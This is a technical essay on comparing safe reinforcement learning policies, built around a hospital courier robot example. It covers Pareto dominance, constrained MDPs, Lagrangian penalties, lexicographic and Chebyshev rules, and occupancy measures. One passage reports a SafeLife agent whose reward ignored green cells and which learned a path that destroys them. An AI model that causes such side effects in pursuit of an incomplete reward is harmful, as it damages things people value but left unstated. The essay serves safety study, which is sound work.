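f(J_r(π′), J_c(π′)) ≤ f(J_r(π), J_c(π′)) ≤ f(J_r(π), J_c(π))

Neither replacement lowers f, because π is at least as good on both scores, and at least one raises f, because π is better on at least one score. So π gets the higher value of f.

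For the converse, suppose that π does not dominate π′. We need only find one strict function that does not give π the higher value. If the two policies have the same return and safety cost, every strict function gives them the same value. Otherwise, π must be worse on return or safety cost, so J_r − λJ_c does not give π the higher value for a suitable positive λ.

- If π has the lower return, make λ small. Let g be the return that π gives up and h the safety cost that it saves. If h is positive, any λ below g/h ranks π′ higher. If h is zero or negative, any positive λ does.
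- If π has the higher safety cost, make λ large. Let k be the extra safety cost and m the extra return. Any positive λ above m/k ranks π′ higher.

This completes the proof. Policies B and D illustrate the last case. B earns 3 more points than D but has one more bump, so D ranks higher for any λ above 3. At λ = 4, B scores 6 and D scores 7.

The converse means that dominance ranks every pair on which all strict functions agree, so a hospital that wants to rank more pairs has to rule out some of these functions. For example, it could decide that avoiding a bump is worth at most 2 points, which would put B above D.

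A hospital that maximises a strict function will therefore never choose A while B is available. Luo and Pappas prove more generally that the best policy under a strict function is Pareto-optimal. If another policy dominated it, that policy would score better. Their theorem applies only when a best policy exists, and Rodriguez-Soto (2026) points out in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that under some scoring functions there is none, even with finitely many states and actions. A comparison between two given policies does not have this problem.

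Rodriguez-Soto also notes that no scoring function can represent certain preferences. The standard example is a lexicographic preference, which gives one objective absolute priority and uses the other only to break ties. Agreement among scoring functions therefore doesn't cover hospitals with such preferences. But any hospital that accepts the three premises will prefer B, whether or not a function can represent its preferences.

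### Functions that ignore some of the harm

The result is weaker for functions that can stay constant as safety cost rises. B still scores at least as high as A, but the two can tie. The simplest example, f = J_r, gives both policies 10 points.

If the scoring function can be flat but never rises with safety cost, B never scores lower than A, so the hospital loses nothing by discarding A. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* warns in a footnote that without strictness, and with no other assumptions, one cannot discard any policy. That is true if the function can be anything, including one that rewards bumps.

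Many papers obscure the difference by calling a function "monotonically increasing", with every objective written as a reward. Hayes and colleagues use the term for strict functions, whose score increases whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, mean only that more of an objective should not lower the score, and they allow an objective to have zero weight. Rădulescu and colleagues use a formula that no function can satisfy, because it requires a policy to score higher than any policy it equals or beats on every objective, including itself. Their explanation in words requires only an equal or higher score.

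Calling a function "strictly" or "strongly" increasing doesn't settle whether it must rank the safer policy higher, because papers define these terms differently. In *Divide and Conquer* (2024), which presents a method for finding Pareto fronts, a strictly increasing function can give two policies the same score when one dominates the other, but a strongly increasing function cannot. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (2023) swaps the two terms, so a strongly increasing function guarantees only that the highest-scoring policy is weakly Pareto-optimal, as A is.

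| Source | Term | Must B score higher than A? |
|---|---|---|
| *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* | strictly monotonically increasing | yes |
| Hayes and colleagues | monotonically increasing | yes |
| Teoh and colleagues | monotonically increasing | no |
| Rădulescu and colleagues, in words | monotonically increasing | no |
| *Divide and Conquer* | strictly increasing | no |
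| *Divide and Conquer* | strongly increasing | yes |
| *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* | strictly monotonically increasing | yes |
| *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* | strongly monotonically increasing | no |

### When nobody knows what a bump is worth

A hospital may think that bumps are probably bad but have no idea how many points to deduct for one. If two policies tie on return, it doesn't need to know. Under J_r − λJ_c, B's lead over A is

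(10 − λ) − (10 − 4λ) = 3λ

B's lead is three times λ, so it is never negative if λ is never negative. If the hospital is unsure of λ, B's expected lead is three times the average value of λ, which is positive if there is any chance that λ is above zero. Suppose the hospital is 90 percent sure that bumps don't matter (λ = 0) and gives a 10 percent chance to λ = 0.5. The average value of λ is then 0.05, so B's expected lead is 0.15 points.

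Such a small lead is decisive only because the returns are equal. If A earned 10.01 points, B's expected lead would be 0.01 smaller, and B would be ahead only if λ averaged more than about 0.0033. The hospital would have to estimate λ at least roughly.

Hayes and colleagues describe a similar uncertainty at wind farms. Operators want to maximize power and limit stress on the turbines, but nobody understands well how that stress affects later maintenance costs. If two control settings produce equal power, operators can reject the one that causes more stress without knowing those costs.

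The argument would fail if λ could be negative, because the hospital would then have to consider that bumps might be good, but premise 2 rules out that possibility.

### Weakly dominated acts in decision theory

B is at least as good as A at every possible value of λ, so we can rank it higher without averaging over conflicting value judgements, which some people distrust. In cases like this, where the result of an act depends on an unknown state of the world, decision theorists extend weak dominance from games to acts, with states in place of the other players' moves. They reject any act that another one weakly dominates.

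Abraham Wald applied this idea to statistical methods. A method is inadmissible if another method's expected loss is never higher, whatever the truth is, and is lower in at least one case. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) both discuss admissibility.

The parallel is exact if we treat each possible value of λ as a state. B ties with A when λ is zero and does better whenever λ is positive, so B weakly dominates A. Hayes and colleagues mention a related interpretation of weights as beliefs about which objective is the "true" one, but add that no observation could reveal the true objective because it does not exist.

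The parallel is looser if return and safety cost are themselves treated as states. Only one state of the world is real, so a weakly dominated act may turn out no worse than the act that dominates it. In Savage's theory, a better result in some state does not matter if the chooser is certain that the state will not occur. Return and safety cost, however, occur together. The hospital gets both the deliveries and the bumps, so a tie on return does not offset the three extra bumps under A.

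B has a better average than A, but it does not weakly dominate A if the states are the different ways a shift could go. If bumps are independent, the robot gets through about 0.6 percent of shifts without a bump under A, and has at least one bump on about 65 percent of shifts under B. B can therefore do worse than A on a particular day.

Removing A from the hospital's list doesn't change the other policies' scores. In a game, by contrast, removing one player's strategy can change which of another player's strategies are dominated, so the order of removal can affect the result.

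### The Pareto principles in welfare economics

Welfare economists use Pareto's idea to compare outcomes for people. The weak Pareto principle ranks one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. The strong principle requires only that at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about combining individual preferences, needs only the weak principle.

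Suppose policies A and B have equal return, but B has a lower safety cost. This is like a choice between two options where one person is indifferent and the other prefers B. The weak Pareto principle does not apply, because it requires both people to prefer B. The strong principle ranks B first, because it requires only that one person prefers B and neither prefers A. One person's indifference is no reason to refuse a change that helps the other, and equal return is likewise no reason to refuse a safer policy.

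However, Hayes and colleagues write that "objectives are not agents" in criticising papers that settle conflicts between objectives by voting. A person has a claim to consideration that a score lacks. A welfare economist can defend the strong principle by pointing to the person who gains, but the hospital has to explain why a lower J_c is good for anyone. Premise 2 explains this only if J_c measures real harm.

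Welfare economists often also want a ranking to be impartial. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalized Gini welfare function, which sorts people's values from lowest to highest and gives the lowest value the largest weight. All the weights are positive, so a policy that Pareto-dominates another scores higher. Swapping two people's values doesn't change the score, because the function sorts the values first. Impartiality between return and safety cost would make no sense, because the hospital can't swap 10 points for 10 bumps and treat the result as equally good.

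Impartiality does make sense between the visitors and the porters. The strong Pareto principle does not favour B when they count as separate groups, because the porters are worse off under B. If each bump counts as −1, the visitors and the porters get (−4, 0) under A and (0, −1) under B. The Gini function, with weights of 2/3 for the lower value and 1/3 for the higher, gives A about −2.67 and B about −0.67, so it ranks B higher.

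Hayes and colleagues describe another test, Lorenz dominance, that needs no particular weights. It sorts the values in the same way, then replaces each with the running total. This turns A into (−4, −4) and B into (−1, −1), so B is better on both. A hospital that cares equally about the two groups can therefore rank B above A, even though B makes one group worse off.

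## How constraints, weights and priorities treat the same tie

Dominance ranks policy B above policy A but leaves B and D unranked, so engineers who must install one policy usually need another rule. They may set a safety budget, deduct a penalty for each bump, give one score priority over the other, or use a Chebyshev score, which is the largest shortfall from an ideal point. Some of these rules rank A and B equally, even though B has the same return and three fewer bumps per shift.

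### The courier's policies under each rule

A constrained MDP selects the feasible policy with the highest return. With a safety budget of d = 5, all four policies are feasible, and A and B tie for first place at 10 points. The rule doesn't compare the costs of feasible policies, so the hospital could end up with either A or B, as it could with any budget of 4 or more. A budget of 2 excludes A and C and leaves B ahead of D, but B is chosen over A only because A exceeds the budget.

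The weighted sum J_r − λJ_c deducts λ points per bump. It gives A a score of 10 − 4λ, B 10 − λ, C 8 − 3λ and D 7. B ranks above A for every positive λ, and they tie only at λ = 0. As λ grows, D passes C at λ = 1/3, A at 0.75 and B at 3.

Under a lexicographic rule that puts return first, A and B tie at 10 points, and the safety cost breaks the tie in favour of B. If safety comes first, the return never matters because all four costs differ.

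For a Chebyshev score (also spelled Tchebycheff), the designer picks a reference point that is at least as good as any policy on both return and safety cost. A policy's score is the larger of its two weighted shortfalls from that reference, and lower is better. With (16, 0) as the reference and a weight of 1 for each point and each bump, A falls short by 6 points and 4 bumps, and B by 6 points and 1 bump, so both score 6. C scores 8 and D scores 9.

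| Rule | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Constrained MDP, d = 5 | A and B tied, C, D |
| Constrained MDP, d = 2 | B, D (A and C excluded) |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0 | A and B tied, C, D |
| Weighted sum, λ = 0.2 | B, A, C, D |
| Weighted sum, λ = 1 | B, D, A, C |
| Weighted sum, λ = 4 | D, B, C, A |
| Return first | B, A, C, D |
| Safety first | D, B, C, A |
| Chebyshev score from (16, 0) | A and B tied, C, D |

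For any finite list of policies, a small enough λ gives the same ranking as a return-first rule, and a large enough λ gives the same ranking as a safety-first rule, but how small or large depends on the list. Suppose someone adds a route that scores (7.1, 0.02). At λ = 4 its weighted score is 7.02, which beats D, whereas a safety-first rule still puts D ahead. A designer can't know before training how small such differences will be. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which proposes a training method for ranked objectives, similarly argues that extreme weights don't guarantee the higher-priority objective.

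### What the largest shortfall leaves out

Designers use Chebyshev scores because weighted sums can miss good policies. Suppose a fifth route scores (8, 0.8). No other route dominates it, but no λ puts it first, because it beats B only if λ is above 10 and D only if λ is below 1.25. As Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, explain, a weighted sum finds only solutions on the convex hull of the Pareto frontier, while a Chebyshev score can find any of them. With (10, 0) as the reference and a weight of 3 per bump, B and D both score 3 and the new route wins with 2.4. (If the hospital is willing to toss a coin between B and D before each shift, it averages 8.5 points and 0.5 bumps, which dominates the new route. The advantage therefore depends on ruling out such mixtures.)

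The drawback is that only the larger shortfall counts. Measured from (16, 0), A falls further short on return than on bumps, so its bumps don't affect its score. Measured from (12, 0), the shortfall on return is only 2, so A scores 4 because of its bumps, B scores 2, and the tie disappears. Whether the rule separates A from B therefore depends on a reference point that the designer may have chosen for other reasons.

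*Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information* (2023) notes that the best solution under a plain Chebyshev score is in general only weakly Pareto-optimal, as A is. It credits the usual fix to Steuer and Choo, who in 1983 added a small multiple of the sum of all the shortfalls. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) uses a multiple of 0.001, mainly for regularisation and tie-breaking. With that multiple, A scores 6 + 0.001 × (6 + 4) = 6.010 and B scores 6.007, so B wins. *Divide and Conquer* uses the same fix in its experiments.

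The plain score also affects what a robot learns. Murillo-González and colleagues point out that its gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, comes only from the objective with the largest shortfall. For a robot on A, that objective is return, so training pushes the robot to increase its return but not to avoid people.

They use a smoothed version in which every objective contributes. If s_r and s_c are the weighted shortfalls on return and safety cost, it is

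μ log( exp(s_r/μ) + exp(s_c/μ) )

where μ sets the amount of smoothing. At μ = 1, A scores about 6.127 and B about 6.007. B stays ahead at any positive μ, but at μ = 0.1 its lead is only about two ten-billionths of a point. The method of Murillo-González and colleagues lowers μ as training goes on, except when the objectives' gradients conflict. The push towards the safer of two tied policies can therefore become negligible by the end.

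### How Lagrangian training reaches the budget

The table compares finished policies, but researchers usually have to train a policy to meet a budget. A common way is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constrained problem into a contest between the policy and a penalty. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a paper on training several agents together, writes the objective as

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r − λ(J_c − d)

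Here λ, the multiplier, is again a penalty per bump, but the training program adjusts it as it goes. Each round has three steps.

1. The robot follows its current policy for a number of shifts, and the program estimates J_r and J_c.
2. The program changes the policy slightly, in the direction that raises J_r − λJ_c.
3. It adds a small multiple η of J_c − d to λ, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative.

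Suppose d = 2, η = 0.1 and λ starts at zero, with the robot on A. The robot exceeds the budget by 2 bumps, so λ rises to 0.2. B is now worth 9.8 and A 9.2, so training moves the robot towards B. Suppose it gets there in one round. B is one bump under budget, so λ falls to 0.1 and then to zero. A and B are then worth 10 points each again, and nothing in the objective keeps the robot on B. It could drift back to taking up to a third of its runs through the lobby without averaging more than two bumps, and λ would stay at zero.

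With d = 5, four bumps are within the budget, so if a robot starts on A with λ at zero, λ stays at zero and B never gains a lead over A. If the engineers start λ at 0.3 instead, it falls by 0.1 per round while the robot stays on A. B's lead is 0.9 points in the first round, 0.6 in the second, 0.3 in the third and zero from then on. Whether the finished robot uses the lobby or the service corridor depends on how much it learns in those three rounds.

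*Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) divides the excess cost by d before adding it to λ. It proves that in this kind of training, if λ never hits its upper cap, the average observed cost over N updates exceeds the budget by at most an amount proportional to 1/N. This is because every excess raises λ, so a lasting average excess would eventually push it past the cap. The guarantee limits only overshoot, so with a budget of 5, a run that averages four bumps and a run that averages one both satisfy it.

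An update can even undo progress towards the safer policy. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adjusts λ between episodes while a trained policy is in use. Its method, A-Lag, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ), where ĉ is the action's predicted immediate cost, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The paper proves that, for a fixed history, the expected predicted cost never rises as λ grows. It therefore never falls as λ shrinks, and λ shrinks after every episode whose cost is under budget, until it reaches zero.

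Suppose each of the courier's runs is one step, with a predicted cost of 0.8 for the lobby and 0.2 for the service corridor, and the trained policy picks each route half the time. At λ = 1, A-Lag would cut the lobby's share to about 35 percent, and the robot would average about two bumps per shift. Because that is below the budget of 5, λ would fall back to zero and the lobby's share would rise to 50 percent again, without increasing the policy's return.

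Kwon and colleagues warn that their proof covers only predicted cost, and that a higher λ may not reduce the actual cost of an episode. In their experiments, policies with A-Lag had a lower average cost than the same kind of policy without it in all five simulated environments. In four of them, the policies with A-Lag also had a lower final return, so the two methods are incomparable there. A-Lag dominates only in the fifth.

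### Penalties that start inside the budget

Some Lagrangian methods do penalise costs below the budget. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) first derives the optimal multiplier for a fixed policy. Minimising λ(d − J_c) over λ between zero and a cap gives zero when J_c is below d and the cap when J_c is above it. Adding a quadratic term λ²/(2β) to this objective removes the jump, because λ then grows in proportion to the excess cost. λ is still zero for every policy within the budget, including both A and B when d = 5.

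The paper's own method, SDLA, adds a second estimate of the cost, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. The multiplier is positive whenever the ordinary average and this weighted average, taken at λ = 0, add up to more than d. Every shift of the courier under a given policy earns the same return, so the two averages are equal and the penalty applies once the average cost exceeds half the budget. With d = 5, A is penalised because its averages add up to 4 + 4 = 8, while B is not because its averages add up to 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty would therefore give a robot on A some incentive to move to B.

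SDLA does not always remove the tie, because it only moves the point where the penalty starts. If the robot used the busier service corridor that scores (10, 2), its total would be 4, which is also below 5. The penalty would be zero, so the robot would have no reason to switch to B and avoid a bump.

Yu and colleagues designed the early penalty to keep training from overshooting the budget, and it seems to work. In a task where a simulated four-legged robot runs under a speed limit, a version that used the quadratic term and started the penalty at the full budget broke the limit in 52.9 percent of logged updates. The rate was 24.8 percent for a version with the start fixed at half the budget, and 6.7 percent for SDLA.

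When they compare finished policies, however, they put in bold the highest average reward among the methods that meet the budget, which is how a constrained MDP would rank them. On the same task, with a budget of 25, PPO-Lagrangian has a reward of 3205.96 at a cost of 22.46, and SDLA has 3200.44 at 19.73. Neither dominates the other on these averages, but the rule favours PPO-Lagrangian because its reward is higher, by less than 0.2 percent. On another running task the rule favours SDLA, with 3026.59 at a cost of 19.81, over FOCOPS, with 2965.20 at 2.37. The bolding doesn't show that FOCOPS has only 2 percent less reward than SDLA, at less than an eighth of the cost.

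### Two ways to combine a budget with dominance

A rule can enforce a budget and then apply dominance to the policies that meet it. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues rank every agent that satisfies the constraint above every agent that doesn't, then compare the agents that satisfy it by dominance on return and cost rate over training.

Putting the budget first can't contradict dominance, but comparing cost rates during training can. A policy that dominates a feasible one has no higher cost, so it is feasible too. But suppose the robot had 0.02 bumps per step while it learned A, and 0.03 while it learned B because it explored more crowded corridors. With d = 5, both finished policies are within the budget and have the same return, so the cost rate puts A above B. This rule makes sense for judging a learning algorithm that will train among real people, which is what Safety Gym was for, but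 it would be wrong for a hospital choosing which finished policy to install.

The averages that Ray and colleagues reported in 2019 illustrate the rule. They are taken over the 18 tasks and given relative to plain PPO. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with a penalty that adjusts during training, and TRPO-Lagrangian adds the same kind of penalty to TRPO, another standard algorithm.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost rate over training | Excess cost at the end |
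|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.245 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.265 | 0.018 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.646 | 0.593 |

CPO, which recalculates its penalty at every update, ranks last because it exceeded the cost budget, even though its return was more than twice that of either Lagrangian algorithm. Both Lagrangian algorithms roughly satisfied the constraint. TRPO-Lagrangian had the higher return but also the higher cost rate, so neither dominates the other. If the comparison had used the final policies' excess cost instead of the cost rate, TRPO-Lagrangian would have dominated.

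The choice of tasks matters as well. On a smaller set of six tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian dominated even on the cost rate, but only by 0.322 to 0.323, with three training runs per task. All these results come from hand-tuned versions of 2019 algorithms, so they are weak evidence of which method is best now.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* defines dominance differently, for problems with several rewards and a set of safety constraints. One safe policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every reward and better on at least one. Costs are used only to determine which policies are safe. The courier has one reward, and A and B tie on it, so with d = 5 neither dominates the other and both count as safe Pareto-optimal policies.

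The definition also lets a policy be Pareto-optimal among safe policies when an unsafe one has better rewards. With d = 0, D qualifies because it is the only safe policy, although every other route earns more. That seems right, since a hospital that allows no bumps can't use the other three routes.

The same paper uses the smoothed Chebyshev score to select a policy, and proves that all policies with the best score have the same value on every reward. But the score doesn't include safety costs, so the hospital can't tell from this result whether it will get four bumps or one. Ray and colleagues would accept this, since they regard anything within the budget as safe enough.

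The paper gives a good reason for not relying on rewards and penalties alone, because if safety is just another objective, whether the policy is safe depends on the designer's preferences between objectives. But a designer could impose the budget and also make the cost an objective. In an episode of fixed length, the designer could do this by adding a reward of 1 minus the cost at each step as an objective. The definition would then rank B above A even with d = 5, and the constraint would still exclude every policy over budget.

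### The case for strict priority

A safety-first rule avoids the tie, but it rules out accepting any additional harm in exchange for return. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives conditions under which a person's preferences rule out such trades. The paper starts with the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. The axioms require preferences to be complete and transitive, and to meet two conditions on mixtures of lotteries.

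- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their ranking.
- Continuity: if q ranks between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that someone who satisfies all of them except Continuity still maximises expected values, but may need several numbers, compared lexicographically.

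Shakerinava and colleagues then add an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery that avoids it. Suppose that for the hospital this outcome is a patient's death. A safe shift that earns 10 points is better than a safe shift that earns 7, but adding any chance of a death to the 10-point shift makes it worse than the 7-point shift. No probability of death makes the two equally good, so Continuity fails.

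If Continuity holds only for safe outcomes and the other three axioms hold for all outcomes, the ranking must be lexicographic. The person first compares the probability of avoiding the terrible outcome, and only if that is equal compares the expected utility when it is avoided. Extending this to decisions over time gives a lexicographic MDP, but requires a further axiom, memorylessness, which means that past events don't change preferences about the future.

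The first number is a probability, whereas J_c is an expected total. Suppose any bump counts as the terrible outcome and bumps are independent. Over five runs, the robot crosses ten risky stretches under A or B, fifteen under C and none under D. The chance of a safe shift is 100 percent under D, 0.9¹⁰ or about 35 percent under B, 0.8¹⁵ or about 3.5 percent under C, and 0.6¹⁰ or about 0.6 percent under A. Ranking the policies by J_c gives the same order here, but the two orders can differ if one policy concentrates its bumps in a few bad shifts.

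Shakerinava and colleagues also argue that lexicographic MDPs are better behaved than constrained ones. With finitely many states and discounting, a lexicographic MDP has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, as an ordinary MDP does. In a constrained MDP, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the robot starts. They trace the difference to Independence, which lexicographic preferences respect and constraints violate.

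The courier shows how this happens. With d = 2, the hospital ranks D above A because A is over budget. Now suppose the hospital tosses a coin before each shift and uses D on heads. If it also uses D on tails, it gets (7, 0). If it uses A on tails, it gets (8.5, 2), which is within the budget and has a higher return. The hospital would therefore choose A on tails, although it would never choose A over D outright. This is odd if the budget separates acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, but less so if the budget is an allowance the hospital is content to use up.

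In an appendix, Shakerinava and colleagues compare the rules on a robot that has to reach a target beyond an unsafe region. Under the lexicographic rule, the robot goes around the region. With a penalty, it takes a shorter path that cuts through part of it. With a constraint, it takes either path, depending on the threshold, and a threshold of zero gives the safe one. For the courier, a budget of zero and a safety-first rule both select D. If building work closed the fenced lane, no remaining route would meet the budget, but the safety-first rule would select B.

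The argument depends on the Safety First axiom, which is plainly too strong when the harm is a bump from a parcel robot. It would rank D above B even if D delivered only one parcel per shift. The paper concedes that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where objectives can't be traded off, and that these cases may be less common in practice. The axiom is more appealing for deaths, although hospitals accept small risks of death in much of what they do.

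Exact ties in safety cost are also rare among trained policies, so a strict safety-first rule would hardly ever use the return. Designers often loosen the rule with a threshold, which makes it behave like a constraint. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls its method for learning from recorded data lexicographic. The primary objective is to minimise cost, but the secondary objective is to maximise reward among all policies whose cost is within a budget, not just those with the lowest cost. Under that definition, A and B tie when the budget is 5.

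The algorithm itself may still favour B, because each training step updates the policy to lower its cost and then to raise its reward. But Yang and colleagues also allow the two phases to run separately. The reward phase then starts from a low-cost policy, and only a Lagrange multiplier and the requirement to stay close to the recorded behaviour limit how far the policy moves.

### Which rules always agree with dominance

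Suppose π dominates π′. A weighted sum with any positive λ is a strict scoring function, so it ranks π higher. A lexicographic rule also ranks π higher, whichever score comes first, because π is either better on the first score or tied on it and better on the second. The repaired and smoothed Chebyshev scores rank π higher too, if both weights are positive and no policy beats the reference point.

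A constrained MDP never ranks π′ above π, but it ties them when both are within the budget and have the same return, and it leaves them unranked when both are over the budget. A plain Chebyshev score never ranks π′ above π either, but it can give the same score to policies that differ only in return or only in safety cost. With (12, 0) as the reference point, policies at (10, 4) and (9, 4) both score 4, because safety cost is the larger shortfall for each. If π is better on both measures, the plain Chebyshev score ranks it higher, and so does a constrained MDP as long as π is within the budget.

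Of the rules discussed here, only Safety Gym's can rank a dominated policy first, because it compares harm during training rather than the harm the finished policy does. A hospital that wants to keep its budget can break the ties by choosing the policy with the lowest safety cost among the feasible policies with the highest return. With d = 5, that policy is B.

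## When returns tie, and how to find the safest policy

With only four policies in a table, the hospital can easily pick the safest of those with equal returns. But a real decision process may have billions of policies, and training usually produces only one. The hospital then needs to know whether other policies earn the same return, and how to find the safest one.

### Rewards that ignore the harm

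Designers create exact ties in return when they leave something out of the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warns that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference" about the rest. The courier's reward doesn't count bumps, so A and B tie.

A documented example comes from SafeLife, a set of grid worlds with patterns of living cells, where an agent can move around and create or destroy cells next to it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows a level where the agent earns 1 point for entering a goal. The reward ignores green cells, and an agent trained on this reward learned a path that destroys fragile green patterns. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) measures the harm as the distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the one that would have developed without the agent.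 An agent that never disturbs the green cells scores zero, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

Every path to the goal earns one point. Without discounting, a path that spares the green cells scores (1, 0) and dominates one that disturbs a pattern and scores about (1, 4). This tie in return follows from the reward rule rather than from measured returns, and discounting can break it. At γ = 0.99, if the safe path is two steps longer, its return is about 2 percent lower, and neither path dominates the other.

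### From visits to scores

A policy's occupancy measure makes it easier to see where ties can occur. It records how often the policy takes each action in each state:

ρ(s, a) = the sum over steps t of γᵗ × Pr(the robot is in state s and takes action a at step t)

With γ = 1, as in the courier's shift, this is simply the expected number of times the robot takes action a in state s. Write r(s, a) and c(s, a) for the average reward and cost of taking that action there. Then

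J_r = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a)

J_c = Σ ρ(s, a) c(s, a)

where the sums run over all states and actions. Under policy A, for example, the robot drives 25 stretches per shift and delivers five parcels, so J_r = 5 × 3 − 25 × 0.2 = 10. Ten of those stretches are in the crowded lobby and cost 0.4 bumps each on average, so J_c = 4.

The visits can't be just any numbers, because the robot has to enter a state before it can act there. For every state s′,

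Σ ρ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving there from s after action a. The left side counts the actions taken in s′, and the right side counts arrivals. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that satisfy all these equations belong to some policy. To recover it, divide ρ(s, a) by the total for state s, which gives the probability of action a in that state. (In a state the robot never visits, it can do anything.)

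A finite problem has finitely many of these equations, all linear, so the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. J_r and J_c are linear in ρ, so the achievable score pairs form a convex polygon. Each corner of the polygon is the score pair of a deterministic policy. Luo and Pappas prove the corresponding result for long-run average costs, and Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026) rely on the discounted version in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*.

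Mixtures of the policies at the polygon's corners can reach every other point in the polygon. In a mixture, the robot picks a policy at random before it starts and follows it throughout. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, call this a mixed policy and distinguish it from one that draws a new action at every step. If the robot picks one policy with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, the mixture's scores are the averages of the two policies' scores, weighted by q and 1 − q.

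Averaging the two policies' action probabilities in every state generally doesn't reproduce their mixture. Suppose one policy turns left at two successive junctions, another turns right at both, and a left followed by a right ends at a locked door. A mixture never reaches that door because it follows one policy throughout, but a robot that tosses a coin at each junction reaches it a quarter of the time. The occupancy formula avoids this mistake because all visits to the junction after a left turn come from the first policy, so the robot always turns left again.

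Sheebaelhamd and colleagues show how much such blending can hurt performance when a system learns from several experts. In their example, a car trained on pooled data from a fast driver and a cautious one would drive fast in some states and cautiously in others. In the worst case they construct, another policy beats the one learned from pooled data on every objective by at least a third of the highest possible return, even with unlimited data.

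### A tie below the highest return

Suppose the hospital opens a shortcut through the outpatient hall. It has three stretches, each with a 0.4 chance of a bump, so a run averages 3 − 3 × 0.2 = 2.4 points and 1.2 bumps. A policy that takes the shortcut for five runs scores E = (12, 6).

E doesn't dominate A, because it causes two more bumps. But if the robot tosses a fair coin before each shift and uses B on heads and E on tails, its scores are

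(½ × 10 + ½ × 12, ½ × 1 + ½ × 6) = (11, 3.5)

This beats A on both scores, so with E available A is no longer even weakly Pareto-optimal.

The same is true of any policy in A's position. Suppose mixtures are allowed, at least one policy dominates π, and every policy that dominates π ties with it on return. Then π has the highest achievable return.

To prove this, take a policy π′ that dominates π. By assumption the two have equal return, so π′ has the lower safety cost. Now suppose, for contradiction, that some policy σ has a higher return than π. Mix the two, using σ with a small probability ε and π′ otherwise. The scores are

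return: J_r(π) + ε [J_r(σ) − J_r(π)]

safety cost: J_c(π′) + ε [J_c(σ) − J_c(π′)]

The mixture's return is above π's for every positive ε. Its safety cost is below π's at ε = 0 and changes in proportion to ε, so it stays below π's for a small enough ε. The mixture therefore dominates π with a higher return, which contradicts the assumption that only policies with the same return as π dominate it.

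If π is A, π′ is B and σ is E, the mixture scores (10 + 2ε, 1 + 5ε), which beats A on both return and safety cost for any ε between 0 and 0.6.

The polygon shows the same result. With the first four routes, its right-hand side is a vertical edge from B up to A, and every policy on that edge earns 10 points. Once E is added, the right-hand side is only the point E, and A lies inside the polygon, so some policies have both more return and less harm than A. The argument also works with return and safety cost swapped, so if a policy is dominated only by policies with the same safety cost, that cost must be the lowest achievable.

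B is still better than A when E exists, for the reasons given earlier. But the hospital can now reject A without them, because even someone who doubts that ties should go to the safer policy would prefer the mixture of B and E to A.

### Which budgets leave a tie

If mixtures of policies are allowed, two optimal policies for a constrained MDP can differ in safety cost only if some policy within the safety budget achieves the highest return possible without that budget.

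Suppose two optimal policies have the same return but different safety costs, both within the budget d. If any policy had a higher return, the hospital could mix a little of it into the safer of the two. The mixture would still be within the budget and would have a higher return than either, so the two policies could not have been optimal. Their return is therefore the highest any policy achieves, with or without a budget.

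When the budget rules out the maximum return, every optimal policy has a safety cost of exactly d, because a policy with budget left over could use it to increase its return. With E available and d = 5, the robot uses E with probability 0.8 and B otherwise, and scores (11.6, 5). With d = 2, it uses E with probability 0.2 and scores (10.4, 2). There is no tie to break at either budget. But with only the first four routes, the maximum return is 10 points, so A and B tie at a budget of 5.

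### When mixtures are not allowed

All of this depends on mixtures, but a hospital might want the robot to follow one fixed route so that staff know where to expect it. *Divide and Conquer* notes that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability. If only deterministic policies are allowed, the achievable scores are separate points.

If the robot must use one of the five routes all shift, B is the only policy that dominates A, and the two tie on return even though E earns more than either. The corollary fails too. With d = 5, E is over budget, and A and B are both optimal at 10 points but have different safety costs. Under this restriction, ties can matter at any level of return, and the hospital needs a tie-break even when its budget rules out the maximum return.

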